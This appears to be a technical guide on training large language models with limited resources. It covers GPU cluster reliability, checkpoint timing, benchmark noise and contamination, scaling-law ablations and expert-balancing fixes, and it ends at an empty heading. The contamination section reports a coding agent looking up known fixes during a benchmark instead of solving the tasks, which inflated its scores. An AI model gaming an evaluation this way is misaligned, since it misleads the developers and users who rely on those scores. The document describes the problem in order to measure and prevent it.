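While working at Google, Tay once accidentally left a 20-billion-parameter model training for a month on the company's own chips, and the run never failed. He suspects that the skill of the people who maintain the hardware matters more than the type of chip. If so, a small team that rents GPUs should probably choose a supplier as much for its support staff as for its hardware.

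Imbue did more of the setup itself. Working with Dell and the cloud company Voltage Park, its engineers prepared 511 machines with 4,088 H100 GPUs, starting with the operating system. About 10% of the machines failed to boot, and around a quarter needed their internal cables reseated. A design error had also split the network into eight separate networks. Doing this work let Imbue use the healthy machines while the others waited for repair, but it took months of attention that a team renting a finished cluster could spend on the model.

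A team needs to test a cluster before relying on it. Imbue checked each machine's GPUs, drives and software, then ran calculations to measure its speed. To test the network, it pushed as much data as possible through every port at once, which temporarily crashed some of the switches. New machines also had to pass a joint test that could take 12 to 24 hours. When a job on 48 machines failed for no obvious reason, Imbue ran smaller jobs on six groups of eight machines and then on eight groups of six. Usually one job failed in each round, and the faulty machine was the one that had been in both failed jobs.

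Small tests can miss problems that appear only at full scale. Solar Open's cluster passed its initial checks on two to four machines, but with 60 machines, loading the data took more than eight hours. The machines were making a huge number of small, scattered reads, which overwhelmed the part of the storage system that keeps track of files. Lablup, which provided the cluster's scheduling software, found this only by combining records from the model's developers, the network and the storage supplier. Reorganising the files and adjusting the storage cut the loading time to under eight minutes. Five organisations ran the cluster together, so Upstage's headcount would understate the work involved.

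Teams also keep spare machines. Imbue recommends having 10–20% more than a run needs. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports that the team behind a 65-billion-parameter model kept four spares for 60 working machines and had hardware faults almost every week. Solar Open had three spares for 60. Hugging Face kept a spare with the whole dataset already on it, because copying the data to a replacement took an hour and a half. Imbue's rule of thumb is that 3% of new machines break each week, but a few bad machines cause most of the trouble. On Solar Open's cluster, three of the 63 machines accounted for over half of the cases in which a machine was left out of a run. Finding and removing such machines early may help more than adding spares.

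Teams can automate restarts. After a crash, Imbue's system tested every machine and relaunched the run from the latest checkpoint on the healthiest ones, whereas Salamandra's developers had to resubmit the job by hand after every fault. Arcee's system sent an alert if three minutes passed without a completed training step. Restarting on the same machines often fails. *Leto* (2026) cites figures showing that it solved 22.7% of failures across 19 large jobs at ByteDance, compared with 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

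Lablup's results for automatic retries are mixed. Four of 12 series of retries (33%) got training running again, compared with 12.5% of manual starts. But a series could contain many attempts, and one failed 30 times in a row. Only 4 of the 61 individual retries worked, or about 7%. The better argument for automation is that it works at night. Median downtime was 1.9 hours with automatic recovery, based on only four cases, and 3.3 hours with manual recovery, which once took 53 hours.

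### How often a run fails

Meta's Llama 3 run is the usual reference point. It had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs:

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours between interruptions

3.1 hours × 16,384 GPUs ≈ 51,000 GPU-hours per interruption

51,000 GPU-hours ÷ 2,048 GPUs ≈ 25 hours

At the same failure rate per GPU, a cluster the size of Arcee's would fail about once a day, or about 32 times in a 33-day run.

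But the rate varies widely. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) gives figures for BLOOM and for Meta's older OPT-175B model, and *TrainMover* (2024) cites one for Meta jobs on 1,024 GPUs. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, report a newer figure from a Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs. The last two columns below convert these figures to the same scale, assuming eight GPUs per server for the 32,000-GPU job.

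| Run | GPUs | Reported failures | GPU-hours per failure | Time between failures on 2,048 GPUs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 384 | 1–2 GPU failures a week | 32,000–65,000 | 16–32 hours | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
| OPT-175B | 992 | Over 40 in two weeks | Under 8,400 | About 4 hours | *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* |
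| Meta jobs | 1,024 | One every 7.9 hours | 8,100 | 4 hours | *TrainMover* |
| Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 51,000 | 25 hours | Lablup |
| Solar Open | 480 | One every 56.2 hours | 27,000 | 13 hours | Lablup |
| Newer Meta job | About 32,000 | 2.3 a day per 1,000 servers | 83,000 | 41 hours | Salpekar and colleagues |

The failure rates differ partly because they count different things. The BLOOM figure covers only GPU failures, while the OPT-175B figure includes other causes. But Meta's newest rate is about 40% lower than Llama 3's, and Salpekar and colleagues credit part of the improvement to fixing specific faults and quickly isolating bad GPUs. A new team on new hardware should probably plan for more than one failure a day.

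Some faults only slow a run down. The GPUs wait for one another at every step, so a single slow one can hold up thousands, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) points out. Imbue traced one gradual slowdown to its own software. Each process paused at a different moment to clear unused memory, and every pause held up all the other processes. Making the processes pause at the same time fixed the slowdown.

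A faulty chip can also produce wrong results while continuing to run, and chips with these defects can pass factory tests. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) notes that Meta attributed six of its Llama 3 interruptions to such errors and that Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini. At Meta's rate, a 33-day run on 2,048 GPUs would have about a 37% chance of at least one such interruption.

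Numerical faults caused by bad servers are rare but slow to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by such faults to seven servers, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. To find bad servers, Meta repeats identical training steps on single machines and compares the results. This only works if the code is fully reproducible.

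### How often to save

A team that saves checkpoints too often wastes time saving, and one that saves too rarely loses more work at each failure. Suppose that a save stops training for a time δ, that failures come at random with an average of M hours between them, and that the team saves every T hours. Saving takes up a share δ/T of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, which adds T/(2M). The total share lost is:

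L(T) = δ/T + T/(2M)

This is smallest where its slope is zero, so that δ/T² = 1/(2M), which gives:

T = √(2 · δ · M)

If each save takes 2 minutes and the cluster fails every 25 hours, the best interval between saves is T = √(2 × 1/30 × 25) ≈ 1.3 hours. Saving and repeated work then take up about 5% of the run. If the cluster failed every 4 hours, the best interval would be about half an hour, and saving and repeated work would take up about 13%.

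The interval doesn't need to be exact, because saving at three times the best interval raises the lost time by only two-thirds, to (3 + 1/3)/2 times the minimum. Solar Open's saves stopped training for an estimated 18 seconds, so the best interval during most of its pretraining was 45 minutes. The team saved every 2 hours and 13 minutes. Lablup puts the resulting lost time at 2.2%, while the formula gives a minimum of about 1.3%. Faster saves and fewer failures reduce the lost time at any interval.

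The formula leaves out restart time. Each Solar Open restart took about 33 minutes of loading, which would take up another 2% of the time at one failure a day. Restarts become a much bigger problem on the largest clusters. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have a failure every 18 minutes and take up to 10 minutes to restart, leaving only 44% of the time for training. Meta had to design a system in which the working part of the cluster keeps training while the rest recovers, which raised the estimate to 80%. With 2,048 GPUs, a small team can stop the whole run and reload the last checkpoint.

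## Measuring progress during development

A team tests its checkpoints to see whether the model is improving. It should build the testing system before it trains anything, because it will use the scores to choose its data, architecture and settings, and a fault in the tests can spoil all of those choices. Hugging Face advises teams to start by reproducing the published scores of the models they plan to compare against, and to read some answers by hand in case the software is extracting them incorrectly. Harvey, which adapts open-weight models for lawyers, also builds its tests before training. Its co-founder Pereyra told other companies in *Building Frontier AI at the Application Layer*: "If you don't have a good benchmark, you can't train models."

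Whenever the training program saves a checkpoint, another program loads it, runs the tests and stores the scores with the settings that produced them, such as the data mix, code version and prompt wording. The team can then compare the run with earlier ones at the same number of training tokens. Hugging Face noticed the effect of SmolLM3's faulty random seeds this way. According to Interconnects, the Tülu 3 team also kept such records, so it could plot its progress over the whole project.

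A benchmark score can mean very little without the model's settings. In December 2026, on a benchmark run by Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 23.9% at its lowest effort setting and 61.4% at its highest. The average cost per task rose from $0.28 to $8.09.

### Bits per byte

During pretraining, the most useful number is usually the model's prediction error on text it has not seen. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, in units called nats. But a tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces leaves the model fewer and harder guesses, so the average loss per token is not comparable between models with different tokenizers. Bits per byte solves this by dividing by the length of the text itself:

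bits per byte = total loss in nats ÷ (ln 2 × total bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts nats to bits. If a model has an average loss of 0.6 nats per token (roughly a 55% probability on the right token) and its tokens average 4 bytes, it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.693 × 4) ≈ 0.22 bits per byte. A second model has a higher loss of 0.7 nats per token, but its tokens average 5 bytes, so it scores 0.20 bits per byte and is the better predictor.

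Small differences in this number can represent a lot of compute. On private code, Magic reports 0.222 for one of its models and 0.202 for another that took 14 times as much compute. The four open models it tested all fell between 0.202 and 0.206.

Bits per byte avoids the problem of base models' sensitivity to prompt wording because it doesn't involve asking them questions. It also picks up gradual progress that a pass-or-fail test would miss. If a correct answer requires 20 tokens in a row to be right, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time will produce the whole answer about 1% of the time. That rises to 12% at 90% per token and 36% at 95%. The pass rate stays near zero and then climbs quickly, while the prediction error falls throughout.

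The main weakness of loss as a measure is that easy text lowers it. Hugging Face points out that training on Wikipedia produces a lower loss than training on web pages, because the next token is easier to guess, but doesn't necessarily produce a more capable model. An average can also hide a decline in one ability, such as mathematics, behind gains elsewhere. Magic therefore tracks 167 subject areas separately, including some it cares little about, such as local news and sport, to see what it is giving up.

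The measure also doesn't test whether a model can finish a task. As a check, Magic put two of its base models through short reinforcement learning runs on mathematics. The model that predicted better then solved 72% of a private set of 400 competition problems, and the other solved 31%. This is encouraging, but two models from one company are limited evidence.

### Tests that work early in training

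Teams therefore use question-and-answer tests as well, but most of these are useless on a small or half-trained model. Hugging Face's playbook takes its criteria for a good early test from Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2025), in *FineWeb2*, a project to build training data in more than 1,000 languages:

- Small models score clearly above chance early in training. If every model is guessing, the test can't separate a good recipe from a bad one.
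- Scores improve steadily as training continues.
- Noise is low enough that a gap between two models reflects their training data.
- The ranking is stable. If model A leads, falls behind and leads again within a few steps, nobody can tell which is better.

Penedo and colleagues tried 197 tests in nine languages on models with 1.46 billion parameters and kept 84 of the tests. They rescaled the scores so that random guessing would score zero. On a test with four options per question, where random guessing scores about 25%, a raw score of 40% becomes (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 20%.

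The question format also matters, because models early in training struggle to choose between options labelled A to D even when they have some of the relevant knowledge. In its small experiments, Hugging Face instead leaves the options out of the prompt and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability, adjusting for length so that short answers have no advantage. It starts using the lettered format during the main run, when that format gives a better signal. In its experiments with 1-billion-parameter models, it did not use tests that require written-out mathematics or code.

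### How big a gain has to be

Any benchmark is a sample of the tasks its designers could have chosen, so its scores have a sampling error. If a model solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error is:

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that scores 70% on 500 tasks has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) ≈ 0.02, or 2 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 66% to 74%, so a new checkpoint that scores 71% may be no better than the old one. Cutting the standard error to half a point would take 8,400 tasks.

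When two models take different 500-task tests, the standard error of the gap between their scores is about 2.9 points, so the gap has to reach nearly 6 points to be convincing. Giving both models the same tasks reduces this error because a hard task tends to lower both scores, and only the tasks on which they differ affect the comparison. If they get different results on 105 of the 500 tasks, the standard error of the gap is roughly √105 ÷ 500, or 2 points. That amount of disagreement is typical, according to a rule of thumb in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared more than 100,000 pairs of models. Two checkpoints of the same model may disagree less, which would make a smaller gain detectable.

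Models also answer the same question differently on different attempts. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus) collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, and found that a model's score could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. Setting the models to choose the most likely token every time did not remove the variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) advises against adjusting that setting to reduce noise and recommends averaging over repeated answers. It also gives formulas for paired comparisons.

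Averaging and pairing work best together. On HumanEval, a test with 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that an unpaired comparison needs a gap of 11 points to show a real difference. Pairing alone reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4. A small team can get some of this benefit with little extra effort by averaging several neighbouring checkpoints. In one comparison of two training runs, averaging five checkpoints raised the gap from 1.7 standard errors to 3.5. The team still needs enough tasks, because more attempts can't make up for a narrow choice of them.

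Even these thresholds may be too lenient. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If so, a reported standard error of 2 points should be between 3.3 and 5 points. A team that tries many changes will also see some apparent gains by luck, so it should repeat a promising result before building on it.

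### When the model has seen the answers

Contamination means that test material has ended up in the training data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test for it on three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt the models about the benchmark's tasks, and all three reproduced the original human fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's identifier.

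Badly written tests made the contamination worse. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One test required a function name that the task never mentioned, so a model that remembered the original code had an advantage over one that wrote a correct fix. OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks are broken too.

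The usual remedy is decontamination, which means finding overlaps between the test and training data and removing them from one or the other. Magic removed any test document that shared a 96-character passage with its training data. To catch copies with scattered edits that break up long matches, it also removed test documents with a high Jaccard similarity to the training data. Jaccard similarity is the share of all the distinct pieces in two texts that appear in both.

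Rewording a test document doesn't always stop a model that trained on the original from predicting its contents. Magic had another company's model reword the documents in its knowledge tests, but NVIDIA's Nemotron still predicted specific numbers and phrases in the medical ones suspiciously well. Magic also can't remove overlap between its tests and other companies' training data. Any such overlap would favour its competitors, which makes Magic's comparisons somewhat more credible.

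An agent can also look up the answer during the test. Cursor found that for 63% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks it solved at its maximum setting, Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. When Cursor sealed the code's version history and restricted internet access, scores fell from 87.1% to 73.0% for Opus and from 74.7% to 54.0% for Cursor's own Composer 2.5. Those drops are far larger than the gains developers usually debate. Teams can block these routes and also read the transcripts to see how the model reached its answers.

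### When the test software changes the score

*Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?* (Thomas, 2026) describes a bug in the code that scored a set of home-trained models. Fixing it changed how those models ranked against each other, although OpenAI's models stayed ahead. A team choosing between its own recipes needs that ranking to be right, so a dispute over Mirendil's test code also concerns its results.

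Correct test code can still give different scores on different machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports running one Claude model on the same command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six memory and processor settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no limits than with the strictest ones. Under strict limits, 5.8% of attempts failed because of the infrastructure, often when a program briefly used too much memory. Generous limits also made the test easier, because the agent could install large packages and try solutions that would otherwise have crashed.

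Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off for each task, and publishing both. Allowing three times the specified resources removed most of the crashes without significantly changing the score. Anthropic suggests treating gaps of less than 3 points on public rankings with scepticism until developers match their setups. Terminal-Bench now uses version numbers to show when changes to the tasks or machines require developers to rerun earlier tests.

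Missing tasks can also affect a score. The research group Epoch AI notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. Counting the missing 23 as failures would lower a score of 70% to 67%.

Bits per byte carries a different risk. It depends on the exact probabilities that the inference software returns, so a small numerical error may distort the score even when the generated text looks normal. Magic ran the open models in two common inference programs, vLLM and SGLang, on two types of NVIDIA chip, and found problems with some of the software's internal components. It then had Fireworks, a company that serves models, check the probabilities in its own software. These checks are particularly important because a team can easily overlook an error that makes a competitor's model look worse.

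### Building tests from real work

A team that keeps choosing whatever raises one score may end up with a model that is good at little else. Pereyra describes models that did well on Harvey's legal benchmarks but had partly overfitted to them, and says that such a model "falls apart" in a more general assistant. Harvey now evaluates each new model with its benchmarks, tests of particular product features, human comparisons and finally user trials. Magic limits overfitting by writing new detailed knowledge tests and running them only once per generation of model.

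A company with a product can also build a private benchmark from the way people use it. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor traces finished code back to the request a developer gave the agent. Each request and its code become a task with a known solution. Many tasks come from Cursor's own engineers and private code, so models are less likely to have seen them in training, and the company refreshes the set every few months. The requests are short and vague, as developers' requests tend to be. One contains only an error report and the word "fix", according to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*. AI agents grade the answers, because a vague request can have many good ones.

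Cursor also runs controlled experiments on live users to catch changes that score well but feel worse to users. Jain reports that the private benchmark's rankings match the results of these experiments better than those of public benchmarks do. Outsiders can't check this claim, and Cursor sells its own models alongside the ones it ranks.

Even a private benchmark can be contaminated. Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included an earlier copy of Cursor's code, so Cursor left that model's score out of its published comparison and began a larger update of the benchmark.

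Some companies can't test models on their customers' work. Harvey's clients are law firms with confidential files, so its lawyers list legal problems and then use AI to generate a realistic set of contracts containing them. The graders therefore know exactly what a model should find. Pereyra admits that these tasks still don't match what customers do, and a model that reviews contracts well may be worse at drafting an email. Magic used real code for its tests, combining its own codebase with private code acquired from other startups.

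## Testing changes on small models before the full-scale run

Once a team can measure its models reliably, it can use small, cheap models to decide how to build the large one. Trying every idea at full scale would take far too long. If the team is considering a new optimizer or twice as many experts, for example, it trains small models with and without the change and estimates the effect on the large one. Researchers use the term "ablation" for a test that changes one part of the recipe and keeps the rest the same.

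### Scaling laws and compute multipliers

The estimate is possible because a model's loss tends to fall along a smooth curve as its training compute grows. A common formula for this curve, known as a scaling law, is:

L(C) = E + a · C^(−b)

C is the training compute, and E is the part of the loss that more compute can't remove, since text is never fully predictable. The constant a sets how large the rest of the loss is at C = 1, and b sets how quickly it shrinks as compute grows. If b is 0.05, ten times the compute removes about 11% of this reducible loss. A team trains its current recipe at several sizes, fits the three constants to the results, and then trains the new recipe at the same sizes.

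A gap in loss is hard to interpret, so teams convert it into compute. If the new recipe reaches a loss of L′ with compute C′, they work out how much compute the old recipe would have needed to get there and divide by C′. The result is the compute multiplier:

M = [a ÷ (L′ − E)]^(1/b) ÷ C′

With b = 0.05, the exponent 1/b is 20, which magnifies small differences. A change that lowers a by 2% and changes nothing else has a multiplier of (1/0.98)^20 ≈ 1.5, so the old recipe would need about 50% more compute to reach the same loss. The exponent also magnifies measurement errors, so mismeasuring the reducible loss by half a percent shifts the multiplier by about 10%.

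Small gains also compound. Thirty changes that each make training 5% more efficient would together make it about 4.3 times as efficient (1.05^30) if their gains didn't overlap, but gains often do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured well-known improvements on small models, separately and then together. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. With the same degree of overlap on a log scale, the thirty 5% changes would produce a gain of about 2.7-fold. A team can avoid most of this error by adding each accepted change to the recipe before testing the next, so that each test measures only what the new change adds.

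### When a small test misleads

A change can help small models and hurt large ones. Suppose that two recipes have the same E, and that the new one cuts a by 2% but lowers b from 0.050 to 0.047, so its loss falls slightly more slowly. The curves cross where:

0.98 · C^(−0.047) = C^(−0.050)

C^0.003 = 1/0.98

C = (1/0.98)^(1/0.003) ≈ 840

The new recipe therefore stops helping at about 840 times the compute at which C = 1.

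| Compute | Reducible loss with the new recipe | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% lower | 1.50 |
| 10 | 1.3% lower | 1.30 |
| 100 | 0.6% lower | 1.14 |
| 1,000 | About equal | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 0.7% higher | 0.86 |

If one unit is 10²⁰ FLOP, the bottom row is a full-scale run of 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly smaller than Trinity Large's. A team that tested only at the smallest size would adopt the change and waste 14% of its compute. A team that tested at the first three sizes would see the multiplier falling, if it could measure loss differences well under 1%.

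An optimizer's advantage in small-model tests can shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Ma, 2025) compares ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The fastest, a group that includes Muon, were 1.4 times as efficient as the standard AdamW at the smallest size but only 1.1 times at the largest. The ranking of two optimizers could also flip during a run, so a comparison that stops early may pick the wrong one.

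The opposite mistake is to reject a change that helps only at scale. *Exploiting Feature-invariant Scaling Laws for Efficient A/B Experimentation in Recommendation Systems* (2026) gives an example from film recommendations, where adding each film's genre made a model worse when trained on a small part of the data but better when trained on all of it. The paper recommends running a series of small experiments and extrapolating from the trend.

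Poor tuning can hide the effect that the team is looking for. Each model has settings to tune, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted scaling laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings per model size, they found no usable law. With 64 combinations they found a rough law, and with 256 an accurate one.

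Small models are much more sensitive to their settings than large ones. About 8% of the combinations that Lourie and colleagues tried came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28% at 134 million. Four random tries would fail to find a good combination 72% of the time at the smaller size and 27% at the larger. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, so a thorough search is practical. Even then, small errors grow when a team extrapolates to predict a larger model's exact loss, and Lourie and colleagues put more trust in qualitative conclusions, such as which of two designs gains more from scale.

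### Magic's testing routine

Magic tests every proposed change to the model, optimizer or data by training three models that span two orders of magnitude of compute. It fits a curve to the results and keeps the change if the curve suggests that the change will help at scale. Every few weeks it trains a model at a tenth of full scale, and every few months it does a full-scale run. In the example above, the change would have a multiplier of 0.99 at a tenth of full scale, so the smaller run would probably expose the problem before the full-scale run began.

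The company adopted this routine after the early failures described above, when it was scaling up from a small dense model designed for very long texts. Before the routine could work, the company needed low-precision arithmetic that trained as well as 32-bit arithmetic, and correct rules for adjusting the settings as models grew. Without those rules, a larger model can do badly because its learning rate is wrong, and the team may blame the change it is testing.

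Magic started with a few big, risky ideas, but most of its progress came from tens of changes whose gains multiplied. Many ideas that won public speed contests for training a tiny model did not help large models. Removing some features found in most language models did no harm at scale.

By Magic's own measurements, V3 was 1.9 times as efficient as V2, V4 was 11 times as efficient as V3, and V5 was 24 times as efficient as V4. The total gain was about 505 times. If that came from thirty changes, each would have to raise efficiency by 23% on average, far more than the 5% in the earlier example. But V2 was a weak starting point. DeepSeek V4 Pro was already 5.6 times as efficient as V2, and Nemotron 3 was 24 times as efficient, so Magic spent part of those two years catching up.

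The table gives the compute multipliers that Magic calculates for V5 against four open-weight base models. A value of 48 means the other model took 48 times as much compute as V5's recipe would need to predict the text equally well.

| Text the models had to predict | DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Worked mathematics solutions | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
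| Research papers, all subjects | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

These figures don't depend on a long extrapolation. A V5 model trained with 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's bits per byte on private code, while DeepSeek's run used 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Magic estimates that matching DeepSeek this way costs about $0.5 million, and that its largest V5 run, which used ten times the compute, cost about $4 million. Magic also says that Kimi K3 and Meta's Muse Spark appear to be 2.5 and 3.3 times as efficient as Kimi K2, which would reduce V5's lead on code to roughly 12 times over Kimi K3 and 9 times over Muse Spark.

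Part of the gap may reflect different goals. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on about 675 tokens per active parameter and V4 Flash on about 2,400. Companies often train a compact model for longer than is efficient because it will be cheaper to serve. Magic doesn't publish its parameter or token counts, so it's unclear how much of its advantage comes from a different trade-off. The worked solutions are also an odd test, because Kimi K3 wrote them. A model trained on a lot of AI-written reasoning may predict them more easily, which could help explain why Nemotron does so much better there than on the other texts.

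V5 is weaker on local news, world knowledge and law. Magic accepts some of this weakness because it wants a model for coding and AI research. DeepSeek and Moonshot build more general models, so they may be using some of their compute on abilities that Magic's main tests don't measure.

Progress also slowed at the high-compute end of V5's own curve. On private code, bits per byte fell by 0.020 when compute rose 14-fold to 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP, but by only 0.008 over the next tenfold increase. Improvement on research papers and mathematics slowed similarly. Some slowing is normal as the loss approaches E, but this looks sharper than one would expect from the smaller runs. A multiplier measured at one scale may therefore not hold at a larger one.

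Magic reports that its largest V5 model scored 72% in the short reinforcement learning check described earlier, close to Kimi K3's 75% and ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro's 65%. The V5 model first passed 90% on AIME 2026, a school mathematics competition, after using about 0.2% as much compute as its pretraining. This is good evidence for mathematics, but it doesn't test the long coding tasks Magic wants the model for.

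### How Microsoft AI accepts or rejects a design

Microsoft AI used a similar method for MAI-Thinking-1 and published more of the details. It built a "ladder" of models whose proportions are all set by the number of layers. The smallest has 12 layers and 365 million active parameters, and the largest has 78 layers and 35.6 billion. Each model has 512 experts per expert layer and uses eight for each token. To test a change, the team fits a scaling law to the current recipe's ladder, trains the proposed design at some of the same sizes, and calculates the compute multiplier, which it calls efficiency gain, at each size. A multiplier that doesn't shrink as the models grow matters much more than a high one on the smallest models. The team adds accepted changes to the next baseline ladder.

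The loss in these comparisons is a weighted average over nearly 40 private tests. Code makes up 50% of it, science and mathematics 17.5% each, general knowledge 10% and other languages 5%. Because the weights fix the trade-offs in advance, it is harder to argue for a favourite idea by pointing to the one test it improves.

Microsoft AI had to decide whether to put experts in every layer, as many models do, or in every other layer, with ordinary dense layers between them. It compared two versions of the first design with its alternating design.

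| Design with experts in every layer | Multiplier measured in FLOP | Multiplier measured in training time |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 384 experts per token | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| 7 of 384, plus one that always runs | 1.03 | 0.82 |

Measured by FLOP, the version with an expert that always runs was 3% better. But it ran more slowly on Microsoft's hardware, and for the same training time it was about 18% less efficient, so the team kept the alternating layers. The team normally compares designs by FLOP, because established designs have had years of software tuning and a new one can look slow just because nobody has optimized it yet. A small team that has to start its run next month probably can't wait for that tuning, and should give more weight to training time.

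Microsoft AI chose 512 experts even though 1,024 did better in its tests, because more experts would have made the model harder to train and serve. Compared with 256 experts, 512 gave a multiplier of 1.19 and 1,024 gave 1.35, with eight active in each case. With 1,024 experts, the multiplier was 1.39 for code but only 1.13 for other languages, so a company that cared more about other languages might have had less reason to consider 1,024.

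Even this method requires a large extrapolation. The comparison of layer designs used models with at most 2.6 billion active parameters. Microsoft AI ran most architecture tests at 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter, so the largest run in the comparison would have used roughly a thousandth of the full run's compute. The final model was pretrained on about 865 tokens per active parameter, so a design's advantage had to hold over much longer training as well as at a larger size.

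Microsoft has since trained a successor with 2.8 trillion parameters, 80 billion of them active, on 16,000 GPUs in 38 days, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026). TecnoAndroid's *Microsoft MAI Base 2* reports that the company says its pretraining is 4 to 12 times as efficient as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The gain is well below Magic's figures but still large, and it makes it more plausible that careful testing can beat DeepSeek's recipe by a wide margin.

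### Arcee's six changes at once

Arcee didn't have time for this kind of testing when Trinity Large went wrong. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital to build an open reasoning* reports that the project cost about $20 million, roughly half the venture capital the company had raised. In the first few runs, the loss fell normally and the router spread tokens fairly evenly among the 256 experts. Then the router began to favour some experts over others. An expert that receives few tokens learns little, so the router becomes even less likely to choose it. Eventually some experts collapsed and the model stopped improving.

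Sirovatka and colleagues tried lowering the learning rate and making two adjustments to the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. Each fix helped for a while, and then the experts collapsed again. With little time left, the team made six changes at once:

- It replaced the method for balancing the experts with a new one, SMEBU, which it had tested only briefly at very small scale.
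- It switched from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the main matrix calculations.
- It added a small penalty, called z-loss, on very large output values.
- It added another small penalty for uneven use of experts within a single sequence of text.
- It increased the number of dense layers at the start of the network from three to six.
- It stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents packed into the same sequence.

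The standard balancing method gives each expert a bias, a number that the router adds to the expert's score when it picks the top four. After every training step, the program raises the bias of underused experts and lowers that of overused ones, always by the same amount. An expert that is 1% too busy therefore gets the same correction as one that is 50% too busy. Close to balance, these corrections overshoot and the biases keep moving back and forth. SMEBU, short for Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, makes the correction depend on the size of the imbalance:

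1. Count the tokens nᵢ that went to expert i, and compare them with the average n̄: vᵢ = (n̄ − nᵢ) ÷ n̄.
2. Limit the result to between −1 and 1: ṽᵢ = tanh(2vᵢ). The tanh function is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out for large values.
3. Multiply by a small step size: Δbᵢ = 0.0005 · ṽᵢ. Then subtract the average of these corrections over all the experts, so that the biases don't drift up or down together.
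4. Average the correction with those from earlier steps: mᵢ = 0.5 · (previous mᵢ) + 0.5 · Δbᵢ.
5. Add mᵢ to the expert's bias.

Suppose the average expert receives 1,000 tokens. An expert that receives 1,500 has v = −0.5 and, before the averaging in steps 3 and 4, a correction of about −0.00038. One that receives 1,010 has a correction of about −0.00001, 38 times smaller, so its bias can settle. The limit in step 2 matters for badly overloaded experts. When the team tried corrections with no limit, the experts balanced quickly at first but training later became unstable. The averaging in step 4 helps cancel out random variation in the token counts.

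After the six changes, the experts stayed balanced and the run finished without any sudden jumps in the loss. The Decoder describes the old balancing method as the root cause, but Sirovatka and colleagues offer that explanation only as a hypothesis, because they had no time to test the changes separately. Z-loss probably did not contribute to the initial recovery, since a bug had set its weight to zero. The team later noticed that the output values were still growing and turned on a much weaker z-loss partway through the run.

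Arcee had trained two smaller models first, and neither had this problem. But both used 8 of 128 experts for each token, or one in 16, while Trinity Large used 4 of 256, or one in 64. So the smaller runs didn't test the lower share of active experts, which seems to have caused the problem. Microsoft AI's ladder kept that share the same at every size, which makes this kind of surprise less likely.

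Making six changes at once was still a reasonable choice. To find out which ones mattered, Arcee would have had to remove them one at a time and run each version long enough for the experts to collapse again, all while renting 2,048 GPUs. Several of the changes had also worked at other companies. The drawback is that Arcee may still be using changes that do nothing. If giving up 8-bit arithmetic was unnecessary, it is probably the most wasteful of these, because 16-bit arithmetic is slower.

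### Marin's changes during the run

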